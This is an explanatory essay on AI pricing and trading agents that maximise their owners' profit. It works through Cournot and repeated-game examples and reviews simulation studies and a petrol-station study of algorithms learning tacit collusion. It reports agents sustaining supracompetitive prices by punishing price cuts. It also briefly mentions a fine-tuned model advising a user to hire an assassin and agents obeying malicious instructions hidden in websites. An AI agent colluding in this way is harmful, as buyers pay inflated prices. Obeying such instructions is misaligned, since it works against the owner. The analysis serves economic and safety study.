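# Self-regarding objectives for AI agents in competitive and collusive markets

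## What is a self-regarding market agent, and why might it seem safe?

A market agent is software that sets prices, places bids or negotiates terms on behalf of a person or a firm. The simplest agents follow fixed rules, such as staying one cent below the cheapest rival. Newer ones learn, some through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and comes to favour those that earned a high score. Others run on large language models and are given their task in plain English. Electricity companies increasingly hand their market strategy to learning software, according to *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026). Hadfield and Koh (2025), in their survey *An Economy of AI Agents*, note that algorithms already drive price setting on digital platforms, and they expect this to increase. The instructions tend to be short. One example, borrowed from the entrepreneur Mustafa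 Suleyman, is to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform within a few months, with no mention of the customers, the suppliers or the other shops on the platform.

This is a self-regarding objective. An objective is the quantity an agent tries to make as large as possible, and the principal, or owner, is the person or firm for whom it acts. A self-regarding objective counts only the agent's own payoff, or its owner's. An other-regarding objective also gives weight, positive or negative, to what somebody else gets. In symbols, let π be the owner's profit and v the payoff of some other party. The agent maximises

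u = π + w·v

and it is self-regarding when w = 0. If w is not zero, everything depends on who the other party is: weight on a rival's profit gives a seller a reason to raise prices, weight on the buyers' savings a reason to lower them. "Less selfish" is therefore no guarantee of anything for the customer.

Game theorists use "self-interested" in a wider sense. In the textbook chapter *Introduction to Noncooperative Game Theory* (2012), self-interested agents need not wish each other harm, or even care only about themselves. *Self-Interested Agents and Utility Theory*, a set of lecture slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, defines such an agent as one that has its own view of which states of the world it likes and acts on that view. A charity bidding for vaccines is self-interested in this sense. Theorems about self-interested players therefore apply to generous players too, and we learn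 much less about an agent from being told that it is rational than from being told that it counts only its owner's profit.

### What the owner wants, what the owner asks for, what the agent does

Suppose a hotel owner buys a pricing agent and tells it to "maximise revenue per room". On reflection, the owner wants a business that earns well for years, keeps its regulars and stays out of court. The goal the agent pursues depends on how its developer trained it, and may match neither the instruction nor what the owner wants on reflection.

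Hadfield and Koh compare the gap between the owner's interest and the typed instruction to a familiar problem with employment contracts, which, like reward functions, never cover every contingency. The gap between the instruction and the agent's behaviour arises because developers train these systems instead of writing out their goals, so that, in Hadfield and Koh's words, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". In their example, researchers fine-tuned a language model to slip security holes into code. The model then also advised a user with marital trouble to hire an assassin, which it had not done before the fine-tuning.

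OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, gives the more mundane example of an assistant that deletes all the files on a desktop when a user asks it to clean up. The same passage covers an assistant that obeys malicious instructions hidden in a website. That risk is directly relevant to a shopping agent, because the seller writes the website.

It is also unclear whether language models have firm objectives. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which models behaved like textbook maximisers of expected utility, and other work that disputes whether their preferences are stable or steerable. The term "self-regarding" therefore certainly describes the instruction an owner gives a language model, but it is only a hypothesis that the model itself is self-regarding.

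These distinctions matter because a market agent can be called unsafe for two different reasons. It can harm its owner, for example by deleting files or buying the wrong product, and the remedy is to align it better with the owner. It can also harm buyers. When a pricing agent finds that high prices are profitable, its behaviour may match both the owner's interest and the owner's instructions, so aligning it more closely with the owner would not protect the buyers. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that aligning each agent with its own user is not enough to prevent conflict when the users' interests diverge.

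### Safe for whom?

At least four parties have a stake in how a market agent behaves. The owner needs it to do the job without causing ruinous losses or a lawsuit. Buyers need a fair price and the truth about the product. Trading partners, such as suppliers or the other side in a negotiation, need it to deal honestly and keep its promises. Rivals have a claim against fraud and sabotage, but not against losing business to lower prices, because that is how competition works.

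The same act can therefore be safe for one party and harmful to another. A price cut hurts rivals and helps buyers, while a tacit truce between sellers does the reverse. Defection, meaning a private gain at the expense of a joint arrangement, helps buyers if the arrangement is a cartel but does harm if it is a supply contract or a shared fishery. Hammond and colleagues accordingly describe collusion in terms of whom it harms, as secretive cooperation between some parties at the expense of others. They treat markets as the standard case in which people should not want AI systems to cooperate, because market efficiency comes from competition.

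### The case for self-regard

The oldest argument comes from general equilibrium theory. In the 1950s, Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu modelled an economy in which every trader pursues only its own interest at the going prices. Hadfield and Koh restate the model's two welfare theorems. The first is that every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient, meaning that nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. The second is that society can reach any efficient outcome by first redistributing what people own and then letting them trade. Neither result requires traders to be kind. AI shoppers that constantly compare prices might bring real markets closer to the model, since they make searching and transacting easier.

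Self-interest also undermines cartels. A cartel needs every member to hold back sales, but each member would earn more by quietly selling extra. A seller that cares only about its own profit is the most likely to do this, which helps buyers. The example below shows how to calculate the seller's gain.

A self-regarding objective is also easier to specify. The owner's accounts already record profit, whereas an agent that must weigh everyone's welfare needs somebody to choose who counts, how to measure their welfare and how to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* raises a version of this worry. If the company trained models to decide which instructions to obey by its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The argument is more about a developer's power than about prices, but it also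 applies to pricing agents, since a shopkeeper might reasonably not want one with the developer's opinions about fair margins built in.

Finally, a loyal agent is predictable. The other side knows whom it serves and can discount its claims accordingly, as people do with a lawyer or an estate agent. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants its Claude models to have, builds on this idea by separating principals, on whose behalf the model acts, from people whose interests merely deserve weight. In a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate to the other party without representing that party's interests. This is loyalty within limits rather than pure self-regard, because Claude must be honest even when a lie would be profitable. Most people who defend self-regarding agents probably have this limited loyalty in mind. Much of the safety then depends on the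 limits, which a reinforcement learner trained only on profit does not have.

The efficiency argument also depends on demanding conditions. There must be many traders, each too small to move the price. Everyone must know what they are buying, and contracts must be honored.

When the buyers are AI agents, it is not enough for each one to be small relative to the market. Hadfield and Koh point out that agents will sometimes misjudge what their owners want, and that prices stay undistorted only if each consumer has little effect on the price and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. A million shoppers using the same model, with the same slight bias towards one marketplace, would not meet these conditions even though none of them has market power.

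Hammond and colleagues illustrate the information condition with the economist George Akerlof's example of used cars, where the seller knows the car's faults and the buyer does not. Selfishness makes this problem worse because the buyer has no reason to believe a selfish seller, even when an honest report would benefit them both. As a result, even a good car may go unsold. A self-regarding agent that has already been paid also has no reason of its own to fulfill a contract, so it will deliver only if a court can compel it or it hopes for further business. Hammond and colleagues find the law underdeveloped on both AI agents' contractual obligations and accountability for the harm they do.

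### Two sellers, one market

Market power is the condition that most often fails for sellers, and a small example shows what happens then. Two firms sell an identical product. Each chooses how much to produce, and the price adjusts until everything sells. Economists call this Cournot competition, after Antoine Augustin Cournot, who analysed it in 1838. It suits goods whose makers commit to output well in advance. (In the main alternative, Bertrand competition, sellers choose prices and serve whatever demand follows.) Let the price be 130 minus the total quantity, and let each unit cost 10 to make. If the firms produce q₁ and q₂, firm 1 earns

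π₁ = (130 − q₁ − q₂ − 10)·q₁ = (120 − q₁ − q₂)·q₁

For any given q₂, firm 1's profit is largest at q₁ = (120 − q₂)/2. A self-regarding firm 1 picks that quantity, and a self-regarding firm 2 likewise picks q₂ = (120 − q₁)/2. Both conditions hold only when each firm produces 40. The price is then 50, and each firm earns 40 × 40 = 1,600. If the firms compete only once, this is the Nash equilibrium, because neither can gain by changing only its own quantity. The price of 50 is the one-shot Nash price, and any price above it is supracompetitive.

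If the two firms acted as one, their joint profit would be (120 − Q)·Q, where Q is total output. This peaks at Q = 60. Each firm would then make 30 units and earn 1,800 at the monopoly price of 70, which both prefer to earning 1,600.

But this arrangement is unstable if the firms meet only once. If firm 2 sticks to 30 units, firm 1's best reply is (120 − 30)/2 = 45. The price drops to 55, and each firm earns 45 per unit, which gives firm 1 45 × 45 = 2,025 and firm 2 30 × 45 = 1,350. The table also shows the buyers' surplus, which is the most buyers would have paid for what they bought, minus what they actually paid. With this demand line, it equals half the square of the total quantity.

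| Outcome | Units (firm 1, firm 2) | Price | Profit (firm 1, firm 2) | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price equal to cost | 60, 60 | 10 | 0, 0 | 7,200 |
| One-shot Nash | 40, 40 | 50 | 1,600, 1,600 | 3,200 |
| Firm 1 defects from the cartel | 45, 30 | 55 | 2,025, 1,350 | 2,812.5 |
| Joint monopoly | 30, 30 | 70 | 1,800, 1,800 | 1,800 |

The defector gains 225, its partner loses 450 and the buyers gain a little over 1,000. So the argument that greed undermines cartels is right, but it doesn't establish that self-regard is safe for buyers. Even without collusion, the two selfish sellers in the table charge five times their cost, and the buyers get less than half the surplus they would have at a price of 10.

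Adding sellers lowers the price. With n identical firms, the Nash price is 10 + 120/(n + 1), so it is 30 with five firms, 20 with eleven and 11 with 119. The welfare theorems describe the limit as the number of firms grows. How close a real market comes to that limit depends on how many firms it has, and making each firm's agent better at maximising profit does not add firms.

### The same market, over and over

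Firms usually compete more than once. Suppose the two sellers meet every period with no known end, and each follows a rule called a grim trigger: produce 30 as long as both have always produced 30, and produce 40 forever after any departure. The threat is credible because producing 40 is each firm's best reply when the other produces 40, so a firm can carry it out without any wish to harm the other.

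Whether the rule holds depends on how much a seller cares about later profits. Let the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight it puts on the next period's payoff relative to this period's. A stream of 1,800 for ever is then worth 1,800/(1 − δ). A defector collects 2,025 once and 1,600 in every later period. Staying in the cartel is at least as good if

1,800/(1 − δ) ≥ 2,025 + 1,600·δ/(1 − δ)

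Multiplying through by (1 − δ) gives 1,800 ≥ 2,025 − 425·δ, and so

δ ≥ (2,025 − 1,800)/(2,025 − 1,600) = 225/425 = 9/17 ≈ 0.53

The numerator is the one-off gain from cheating, and the denominator is the fall in profit from the cheater's best period to the punishment. The threshold does not depend on the figures 130 and 10. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Networks Problem Set #9* sets the same exercise in a market scaled so that each firm's Nash output is one third, and the threshold is again 9/17.

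A threshold of 0.53 is low. A firm that discounts money at 10 per cent a year has a discount factor of about 0.91 if it sets its output annually and above 0.999 if it adjusts daily. The discount factor also accounts for the chance that the market ends, so two sellers who expect only an even chance of meeting again fall just short of the threshold, however patient they are. Slower detection raises the threshold. If cheating can go unnoticed for two periods instead of one, the threshold becomes the square root of 9/17, or about 0.73. Software that reprices often and monitors rivals closely raises the discount factor and lowers the threshold, which makes collusion easier to sustain.

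Adding firms, by contrast, makes collusion harder to sustain. The same calculation gives a threshold of 0.64 with five sellers and 0.75 with ten, because each member's share of the monopoly profit shrinks while the gain from cheating stays large. Collusion also fails if everyone knows which period is the last. No punishment can follow the final period, so both firms produce 40 in it. That leaves them nothing to threaten in the period before, so they produce 40 then too, and so on back to the first period.

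Sellers with a discount factor below the 9/17 threshold can still partly collude. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Implicit Cartels* derives the best output that a grim trigger can support at any discount factor. In this market, sellers with a discount factor of only 0.3 can hold output at about 34.5 units each, which puts the price near 61 and profits near 1,760. This gets them most of the way to the cartel outcome, even though the 9/17 threshold alone would suggest that they are too impatient to collude.

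Selfish sellers have a much stronger threat than reverting to Nash forever, which is a harsher but shorter punishment. The same lecture notes describe "carrot and stick" strategies, in which firms answer a deviation with a brief spell of very high output and then return to the cartel. Suppose the punishment is one period at 50 units each, during which the price falls to 30 and each firm earns 1,000. If a firm shirks the punishment, it restarts. Cheating on the cartel gains 225 and costs 1,800 − 1,000 = 800 one period later. Shirking the punishment also gains 225 (the best reply to 50 units is 35, which earns 1,225) and again costs 800 a period later. Neither deviation is profitable once δ reaches 225/800, or about 0.28.

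Sellers can also collude without observing each other perfectly. Kosenok (2005), in *Efficient Collusion with Private Monitoring*, studied a repeated duopoly in which neither firm sees the other's output and each observes only a noisy price. The firms can still sustain the full cartel output with a slightly modified grim-trigger strategy, provided the noise is not too widely spread.

### The folk theorem

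These cases are examples of a more general result called the folk theorem, so named because game theorists knew it before anyone published it. A payoff is feasible if some combination of actions produces it, and individually rational if each player gets at least what it could secure even if all the others worked against it. The online tutorial *Repeated Games* gives the standard conclusion that repetition can sustain any feasible, individually rational payoffs in equilibrium if players are patient enough. Such games were customarily studied without discounting, and Fudenberg and Maskin's paper on the theorem notes that Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, was an early exception.

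In the two-seller market, the worst firm 2 can do to firm 1 is to put 120 units on the market, which drives the price down to cost and leaves firm 1 with no profit. So, if the sellers are patient enough, almost any division of profits can be an equilibrium as long as both earn something and the total is at most 3,600. These equilibria include the Nash outcome, the monopoly outcome, a cartel in which one firm earns 3,000 and the other 600, and arrangements in which each firm earns less than 1,600.

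This defeats the simple case for self-regard. The same objective, in which each seller cares only about its own profit, breaks the cartel when the sellers meet once but can hold it together when they meet repeatedly. To predict what price a self-regarding agent will charge, one also has to know how often the sellers meet, how many there are, what they can observe and how heavily they discount the future.

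### Tacit and explicit collusion

The sellers in the repeated market never spoke. Their collusion was tacit, meaning that they kept prices high through their conduct alone. Explicit collusion involves communication and an agreement. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), a position paper on agents built from language models, reports that the major economies penalise explicit collusion, while tacit collusion is largely legal, though it may do just as much harm. Tacit collusion is also harder to prove, because two chatbots that each noticed that undercutting is unprofitable would leave very little of the evidence that emails about a joint price rise would give a prosecutor. The paper adds that the law assumes firms decide independently and in their own interest. Two sellers who each produce 30 units for fear of the grim trigger fully satisfy that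 assumption.

The line between the two kinds may blur for software. Hammond and colleagues observe that AI agents can communicate in ways unlike human communication, and that agents with a common origin can make correlated decisions without exchanging messages. Intent is also a difficulty, because an owner who asks for profit may get tacit collusion without wanting it or knowing about it. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* raises this possibility for power markets in particular, where a few firms compete repeatedly.

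Researchers measure how far sellers have got with a collusion index, the share of the gap between Nash profit and monopoly profit that they capture:

index = (actual profit − Nash profit)/(monopoly profit − Nash profit)

The index is 0 at the Nash outcome and 1 at the monopoly outcome. In the example, at a price of 60 each firm sells 35 units and earns a profit of 1,750, so the index is (1,750 − 1,600)/(1,800 − 1,600) = 0.75, although the price has risen only halfway from 50 to 70. Profit is flat near its peak, so a high index can occur at a price well below the monopoly level. Calculating the index also requires knowing the demand curve. An experimenter who designed the simulated market knows it but a regulator does not, which is one reason so much of the evidence on collusion by software comes from simulations.

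The law tolerates tacit collusion largely because of a belief that people are bad at it. The folk theorem shows that high prices can be an equilibrium, but it doesn't explain how sellers would settle on one of the many possible equilibria, and some scholars have argued that sellers cannot sustain high prices without communicating. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* sets out this reasoning and disputes that it extends to AI. The belief is about human managers, and learning algorithms have already reached supracompetitive prices in laboratory markets without communicating.

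## Do learning algorithms that maximise profit end up colluding?

In simulated markets with two sellers, learning algorithms that maximise profit usually end up charging well above the one-shot Nash price. Economists have reproduced this result many times, but they disagree about why it happens. The algorithms may have learned to punish price cuts, as the firms in the repeated Cournot market do, or they may have failed to discover that cutting the price is profitable. The reason matters in real markets, because high prices caused by a mistake should disappear once one seller buys better software.

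### How a Q-learner sets its price

Most of the experiments use Q-learning, a method that the computer scientist Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989. The algorithm keeps a table with a row for every state, meaning every situation it can tell apart, and a column for every price it can charge. The number in a cell, Q(s, a), estimates the total discounted profit the seller will earn if it charges price a in state s and chooses well from then on. After each period the algorithm corrects one cell, the one for the price it has just charged:

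new Q(s, a) = (1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·[π + δ·max Q(s′, a′)]

π is the profit the seller just earned, s′ is the state it has moved into, and δ is the discount factor. max Q(s′, a′) is the highest number in the row for s′, so it estimates the best the seller can do from that state. The expression in square brackets is a new estimate of the value of charging the price a, and the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, determines how far the old estimate moves towards it.

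Suppose both sellers charged a high price last period, and one seller's table values undercutting at 600. That seller undercuts and earns 41, a high profit for one period. But the market is now in a state where one seller has just undercut the other, and the highest value in the table for that state is only 520. With α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95, the new estimate for undercutting is 0.85 × 600 + 0.15 × (41 + 0.95 × 520), or about 590. The estimate fell even though the price cut made money, because the cut led to a worse state. After enough such updates, undercutting may have a lower value in the table than leaving the price unchanged. The formula doesn't include the rival's profit, so the objective is purely self-regarding.

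An algorithm that always charged the price it rated highest would never learn about other prices, so pricing algorithms explore by charging a random price with some probability ε. A single Q-learner in a stable environment is guaranteed to find the best policy if it explores enough. Two learners don't have this guarantee, because each is part of the other's environment and keeps changing.

### The standard test market

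Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, ran the experiment that most later work builds on or attacks. Their two sellers set prices rather than quantities. The products are similar but not identical, and each unit costs 1 to make. Demand follows a logit formula, which spreads customers smoothly between the sellers instead of sending all of them to the cheapest. With 100 potential customers, seller 1 serves

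q₁ = 100·e^(4(2 − p₁)) / [e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1]

The 2 stands for the product's quality, the 4 for how sharply customers react to price, and the final 1 for the option of buying nothing. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026), a theoretical paper, describes this kind of market as the field's standard benchmark.

den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, give the exact reference points. The one-shot Nash price is 1.4729. Each seller then serves about 47 customers and earns about 22. The monopoly price is 1.925, at which each seller serves about 36 customers and earns about 34, or 51 per cent more. Only 6 customers in 100 go without the product at the Nash price, compared with 27 at the monopoly price.

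A seller whose rival charges the monopoly price does best in that period by charging about 1.66, which earns it about 41.2. The grim-trigger calculation from the Cournot market then gives a threshold discount factor of (41.2 − 33.75)/(41.2 − 22.3), or 0.39. Calvano and colleagues set the discount factor at 0.95, so in theory these sellers are easily patient enough to sustain the monopoly price. The experiment tested whether they would learn to do so by trial and error.

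### What the algorithms learned

Each algorithm chose among 15 prices, from slightly below the Nash price to slightly above the monopoly price. Its state was the pair of prices from the previous period, so there were 225 possible states, and its table had 3,375 cells, one for each combination of state and price. The exploration probability started at 1 and decayed as e^(−βt), where t is the number of periods elapsed. In the version Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, β was 0.000004, so an algorithm still priced at random about two-thirds of the time after 100,000 periods and about 2 per cent of the time after a million.

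They tried 10,000 combinations of α and β and ran 1,000 sessions for each. A session counted as converged once neither algorithm's preferred price in any state had changed for 100,000 periods. Nearly all sessions converged, taking from about 400,000 to several million periods. The average collusion index was between 0.70 and 0.90 across the combinations, and 0.85 for the one they examined closely. Prices rarely reached the monopoly level. The two algorithms settled on the same constant price in only 28 per cent of sessions. In the others, they held different prices or moved in cycles, mostly of two periods.

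High prices alone don't establish collusion, so Calvano and colleagues computed the best possible reply to each algorithm's final strategy. In about half of the sessions, neither algorithm could have earned more by changing only its own strategy. Across all sessions, the shortfall from the best reply averaged 0.2 per cent of profit.

They also took away what collusion needs. An algorithm with no memory cannot punish anybody, and without memory the index was only slightly higher than the 0.12 that rounding the Nash price up to the nearest available price would produce. Impatience had a similar effect, with the index falling to 0.16 at a discount factor of 0.35. (It rose again slightly below that, probably because the discount factor also affects the speed of learning.)

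In the best-known test, two algorithms were left to converge, and one was then forced to cut its price for a single period. When prices had settled at 1.78, for example, the other algorithm responded by cutting its own price by about 13 per cent, to roughly 1.54, whether the forced cut was large or small. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The algorithm that had undercut lost 3 to 4 per cent of its discounted profit on average, and the cut was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases. After a small forced cut, both algorithms priced below it in the next period, which is consistent with punishment but would be odd if prices were simply drifting back to their earlier level.

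This resembles the carrot-and-stick strategies from the theory of repeated games, but it is milder because prices stay above the Nash level throughout. Grim triggers never appeared. Calvano and colleagues explain that exploration rules them out, because sooner or later one algorithm tries a low price at random, and both would then be stuck in the punishment.

Collusion weakened slowly as the number of sellers grew, with an index of 0.64 for three sellers and 0.56 for four. The index was 0.71 when one seller's cost was a quarter of the other's, and 0.70 to 0.80 when demand fluctuated at random. A competitor that entered and left unpredictably disrupted collusion most. The index then fell below 0.60, the algorithms reached an equilibrium in fewer than a tenth of sessions, and many price cuts became profitable.

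Later studies have varied the market and the algorithm. In *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, Klein (2021) had the two sellers take turns setting prices. His Q-learners converged to collusive equilibria when there were few possible prices, and when there were more, they increasingly moved in price cycles that were still supracompetitive. *Algorithmic collusion: A critical review* (2021) describes a study that replaced Q-learning's table with a neural network. The network learned to collude faster than ordinary Q-learning but ended up with lower profits, and it exploited an ordinary Q-learner when the two were paired.

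Werner (2025) put people and self-learning algorithms in the same market, which is directly relevant to the legal assumption that tacit collusion is too hard to achieve to be a concern. In markets with two sellers, prices stayed level or rose as algorithms replaced people. With three sellers, algorithms weakened competition if most firms used them and the human sellers were inexperienced.

### Punishment, or a failure to compete?

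Sellers can also reach high prices by mistake, and a market with only two prices is enough to see how. Let each seller charge either the Nash price or the monopoly price. The demand formula gives these profits for the seller choosing the row:

| | Rival charges 1.47 | Rival charges 1.93 |
|---|---|---|
| Charge 1.47 | 22 | 37 |
| Charge 1.93 | 12 | 34 |

Two Q-learners that have no memory and give no weight to future profit can both end up charging the high price, even though the low price earns more whatever the rival does. Suppose each starts with a profit estimate of 30 for the low price and 25 for the high price. Both charge the low price and earn 22, so that estimate falls. After seven periods (with a learning rate of α = 0.15) it drops below 25, and both switch to the high price together because they have earned the same profits. They now earn 34 each, and the estimate for the high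 price rises towards that figure. The estimate for the low price stays near 24.6 because it updates only when that price is charged, although a learner that switched back alone would now earn 37.

Only exploration can correct the frozen estimate of what undercutting is worth. One experiment raises it to about 26.5, but undercutting looks better than staying only after about nine experiments, all made while the rival stays at the high price. If exploration has nearly stopped by then, the sellers may stay at the monopoly price indefinitely, even though neither is punishing anything or expects to be punished.

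Several critics think something similar explains the published results. Two of the main contributions, according to *Learning to Charge More* (2025), are Abada and Lambin (2023), who attribute the seemingly collusive outcomes to imperfect exploration rather than to sophistication, and Banchio and Mantegazza (2023), who show that independent learners can come to synchronise their actions without any coordination. The learners in the example above moved together because they started with identical estimates, but in Banchio and Mantegazza's account learning itself can produce the coupling. This matters because a learner whose rival always moves with it hardly ever sees what happens when it undercuts alone.

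Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, changed how the algorithms update. Ordinary Q-learning is asynchronous, meaning it corrects only the cell for the price charged. A synchronous learner also calculates what every other price would have earned that period and corrects those cells too. In the two-price market, it would immediately calculate the 37 and undercut. Asker and colleagues found that perfect synchronous updating leads to competitive prices when the algorithms put no weight on future profit. These learners had the same self-regarding objective as the asynchronous ones but used more information about the market.

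In *Algorithmic Collusion: Genuine and Spurious*, Calvano and colleagues replied that the algorithms in that work explore mechanically, unlike those in the earlier literature. They added that asynchronous algorithms which explore at random do learn genuinely collusive strategies. They had raised the same suspicion about others in 2020. In an early study by Waltman and Kaymak (2008), Q-learners in a Cournot market restricted output even more when they were short-sighted and had no memory, which a failure to learn can explain but collusion cannot.

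den Boer and colleagues mounted the most thorough attack. Working through a two-price version of the market, they found that the algorithms did not systematically learn collusive strategies and that a substantial share of the high final prices did not come from collusive equilibria. They also showed that non-collusive strategies can generate the same price pattern after a forced cut. One can see how this might happen from something Calvano and colleagues reported themselves: away from the prices the algorithms settled on, their responses varied erratically from session to session and averaged out at fairly competitive levels. Almost any disturbance would then send prices down for a while before they returned.

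This weakens the forced price cut as evidence. The best-reply calculation is harder to explain away because it doesn't depend on how anyone interprets a price pattern. So is the fact that the high prices largely vanished when Calvano and colleagues removed memory or patience. At least some Q-learners therefore seem to learn strategies under which undercutting would not raise their profits. But only half of the sessions passed the best-reply test exactly, and results from the two-price market suggest that the share depends heavily on the set-up.

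### Would firms ever get that far?

The practical objections are stronger. A typical session took about 850,000 periods to converge, which is 97 years at one price change an hour and more than a year and a half at one a minute. With a discount factor of 0.95 per period, profit 100 periods ahead counts for 0.6 per cent of profit today, so the sellers place practically no value on the converged state that the experiment measures. The final version of *Artificial Collusion*, which den Boer and colleagues published in June 2026, therefore concludes that Q-learning can reach collusive equilibria only on timescales that are irrelevant to the firm's own objective.

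Calvano and colleagues answer that profits start to rise long before convergence and that firms could train their algorithms in simulation first. They tested how well such training carries over by pairing algorithms that had each learned with a different partner. The collusion index dropped from 0.85 to about 0.20, so most of what an algorithm had learned was specific to its old partner. The index then recovered to somewhat below its original level, in less than a tenth of the time the original learning took.

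The final version of *Artificial Collusion* adds an objection to the experiment's assumption that both firms commit to the same algorithm, with the same settings and list of prices, and start it at the same moment. A firm would do better with the first alternative pricing rule that den Boer and colleagues tried, and they think rivals this synchronised would probably need an explicit cartel agreement. As further support, they cite Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2022), who found that more sophisticated algorithms defect to competitive prices.

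Conjeaud's *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) relaxed one of these commitments by letting each owner choose how much its Q-learner explores. All the equilibria of that choice were collusive, meaning that both owners earned more than in the one-shot Nash equilibrium. The owners tended to choose too much exploration, which lowered their joint profit but did not restore competition. However, both still had to use Q-learning, and *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) notes that there is little evidence that real pricing software widely uses it. The slow start is also a feature of algorithms that begin with an empty table, and a language model may not share it because it already has some knowledge of pricing.

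### Two routes to high profits in a trading market

So far, punishment and faulty learning have appeared as rival explanations of one experiment. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) found both in a simulated financial market, under different conditions.

The informed traders in this model are Q-learners who know what an asset is really worth. They trade against noise traders, who buy and sell for reasons unrelated to the asset's value; investors who respond to the price but not to information about the asset; and a market maker, who sets the price. An informed trader earns money by buying when the asset is cheap, but heavy buying raises the price and reveals what the trader knows. As in a Cournot cartel, the informed traders together would earn the most if each held back, but each is tempted to trade more.

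The traders cannot see one another's orders, but they can watch the price. Under a price-trigger strategy, which Edward Green and Robert Porter described in 1984, everybody trades cautiously until the price strays far from the level that cautious trading would produce, and then everybody trades aggressively for a time. For this to work, traders must be able to detect cheating clearly from the price, so there cannot be much noise trading. The informed traders' orders must also leave the price far enough from the asset's value for information to stay profitable, so the market cannot be too efficient. When both conditions held, the Q-learners learned price-trigger strategies. Dou and colleagues proved that no such equilibrium exists for rational traders when noise or price efficiency is high. The Q-learners did not learn the strategy under those conditions, but they still made supracompetitive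 profits.

The reason was a bias in the learning. Suppose a cautious strategy always earns 10 and a bold one earns either 30 or −6 with equal probability, which averages 12. A learner with α = 0.15 that ignores the future starts with the correct estimate of 12 for the bold strategy. One bad draw lowers the estimate to 9.3, which is below 10, so the learner drops the strategy and stops collecting the evidence that would correct the mistake. A good draw only delays this, because the learner keeps playing the bold strategy until bad draws push the estimate below 10. With α = 0.01, the same bad draw would lower the estimate only to 11.8. Dou and colleagues call this bias over-pruning. When all the informed traders share it, they all trade cautiously, and each profits from the others' caution.

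The two routes respond differently when conditions change, which gives researchers a way to tell them apart.

| | Price triggers | Shared learning bias |
|---|---|---|
| When it occurs | Little noise trading and low price efficiency | Much noise trading or high price efficiency |
| Less noise trading | More collusion | Less collusion |
| More patient traders | More collusion | Little change |
| Who mainly pays | Investors who ignore information | Noise traders |

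Calvano and colleagues' result looks more like the first route by the patience test, since their collusion index fell steeply as the sellers became less patient. Dou and colleagues also gave all their traders the same algorithm and settings. They doubt that a trader would switch to better software, because the others would follow and everybody's profits would disappear. That argument assumes that the traders' owners foresee this and hold back from switching, which is itself a form of tacit collusion.

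### Electricity generators

In *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, an August 2026 study, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou tried to separate collusion from ordinary market power. They simulated four generators on a network of seven locations, each bidding to maximise its own cumulative profit. After every round, each generator observed its own output and profit and the price at each location, but not the other generators' bids. The generators learned with TD3, which uses neural networks instead of a table.

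The study covered 18 environments, which combined three levels of demand, three degrees of difference between the generators' costs, and power lines with or without capacity limits. Each run lasted 100,000 rounds. Markups over the truthful-bidding price were modest without line limits and much higher with them. The higher markups do not alone indicate collusion, because a generator can charge more when a congested line keeps cheaper power out, whatever the other generators do.

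The researchers therefore picked three suspicious environments, all with line limits, and applied three tests to each. They forced one generator to chase short-run profit and checked whether the others responded by lowering their bids. They retrained the agents with very little memory and almost no weight on the future. Finally, they let the generators take turns at making their best short-run reply, to see whether this would pay at first and then leave them worse off.

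Two of the three environments, both with low demand, gave results consistent with tacit collusion on every test. In the third, with medium demand, the agent forced to deviate kept its gain and no other agent retaliated, so the high prices there probably came from market power alone. In the low-demand environments, retraining the agents without memory and patience eliminated the punishments but did not systematically lower bids, so congested lines were evidently supporting much of the markup there too.

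The researchers chose the three environments because they looked suspicious and did not apply the tests to the other 15, so two out of three is not an estimate of how often collusion occurs. The training method is also a limitation, because the part of the software that evaluated the agents' bids during training could use joint information about the whole market. The agents bid separately afterwards, but real competitors would not normally train on shared information.

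### Petrol stations in Germany

Evidence from real markets is scarcer. The best-known study is by Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu, who examined German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available there around 2017. In the 2020 version of their paper, stations that adopted the software raised their margins by about 9 per cent on average, but adopters with no local competitor did not. In markets with two stations, margins rose by 28 per cent if both adopted the software and did not change if only one did.

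Better demand prediction alone is unlikely to explain this pattern, since a station without competitors would benefit from that too. The increase also built up over time, which is consistent with algorithms gradually learning not to undercut each other.

But Assad and colleagues could not observe the algorithms. No public record listed which stations had bought the software, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and faster reactions to rivals. Some of the stations they classified as adopters may have changed their pricing for other reasons. Stations also choose whether to adopt, and the researchers tried to correct for this by using the decisions of each brand's headquarters. Even if the correction works, it doesn't show how the software set prices. The software might have learned to punish price cuts, or followed a fixed rule such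 as matching the station across the road. *Learning to Charge More* summarises theoretical work by Brown and MacKay (2023), which showed that simple pricing rules can raise prices without explicit coordination.

The stations were almost certainly not using the Q-learning algorithm from Calvano and colleagues' 2020 experiment and training it from scratch. They changed prices about once an hour, and their margins rose within a couple of years, which allows for roughly 17,500 price changes. The algorithm in the experiment typically needed about fifty times as many periods to settle.

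## Which results of game theory hold for agents that learn?

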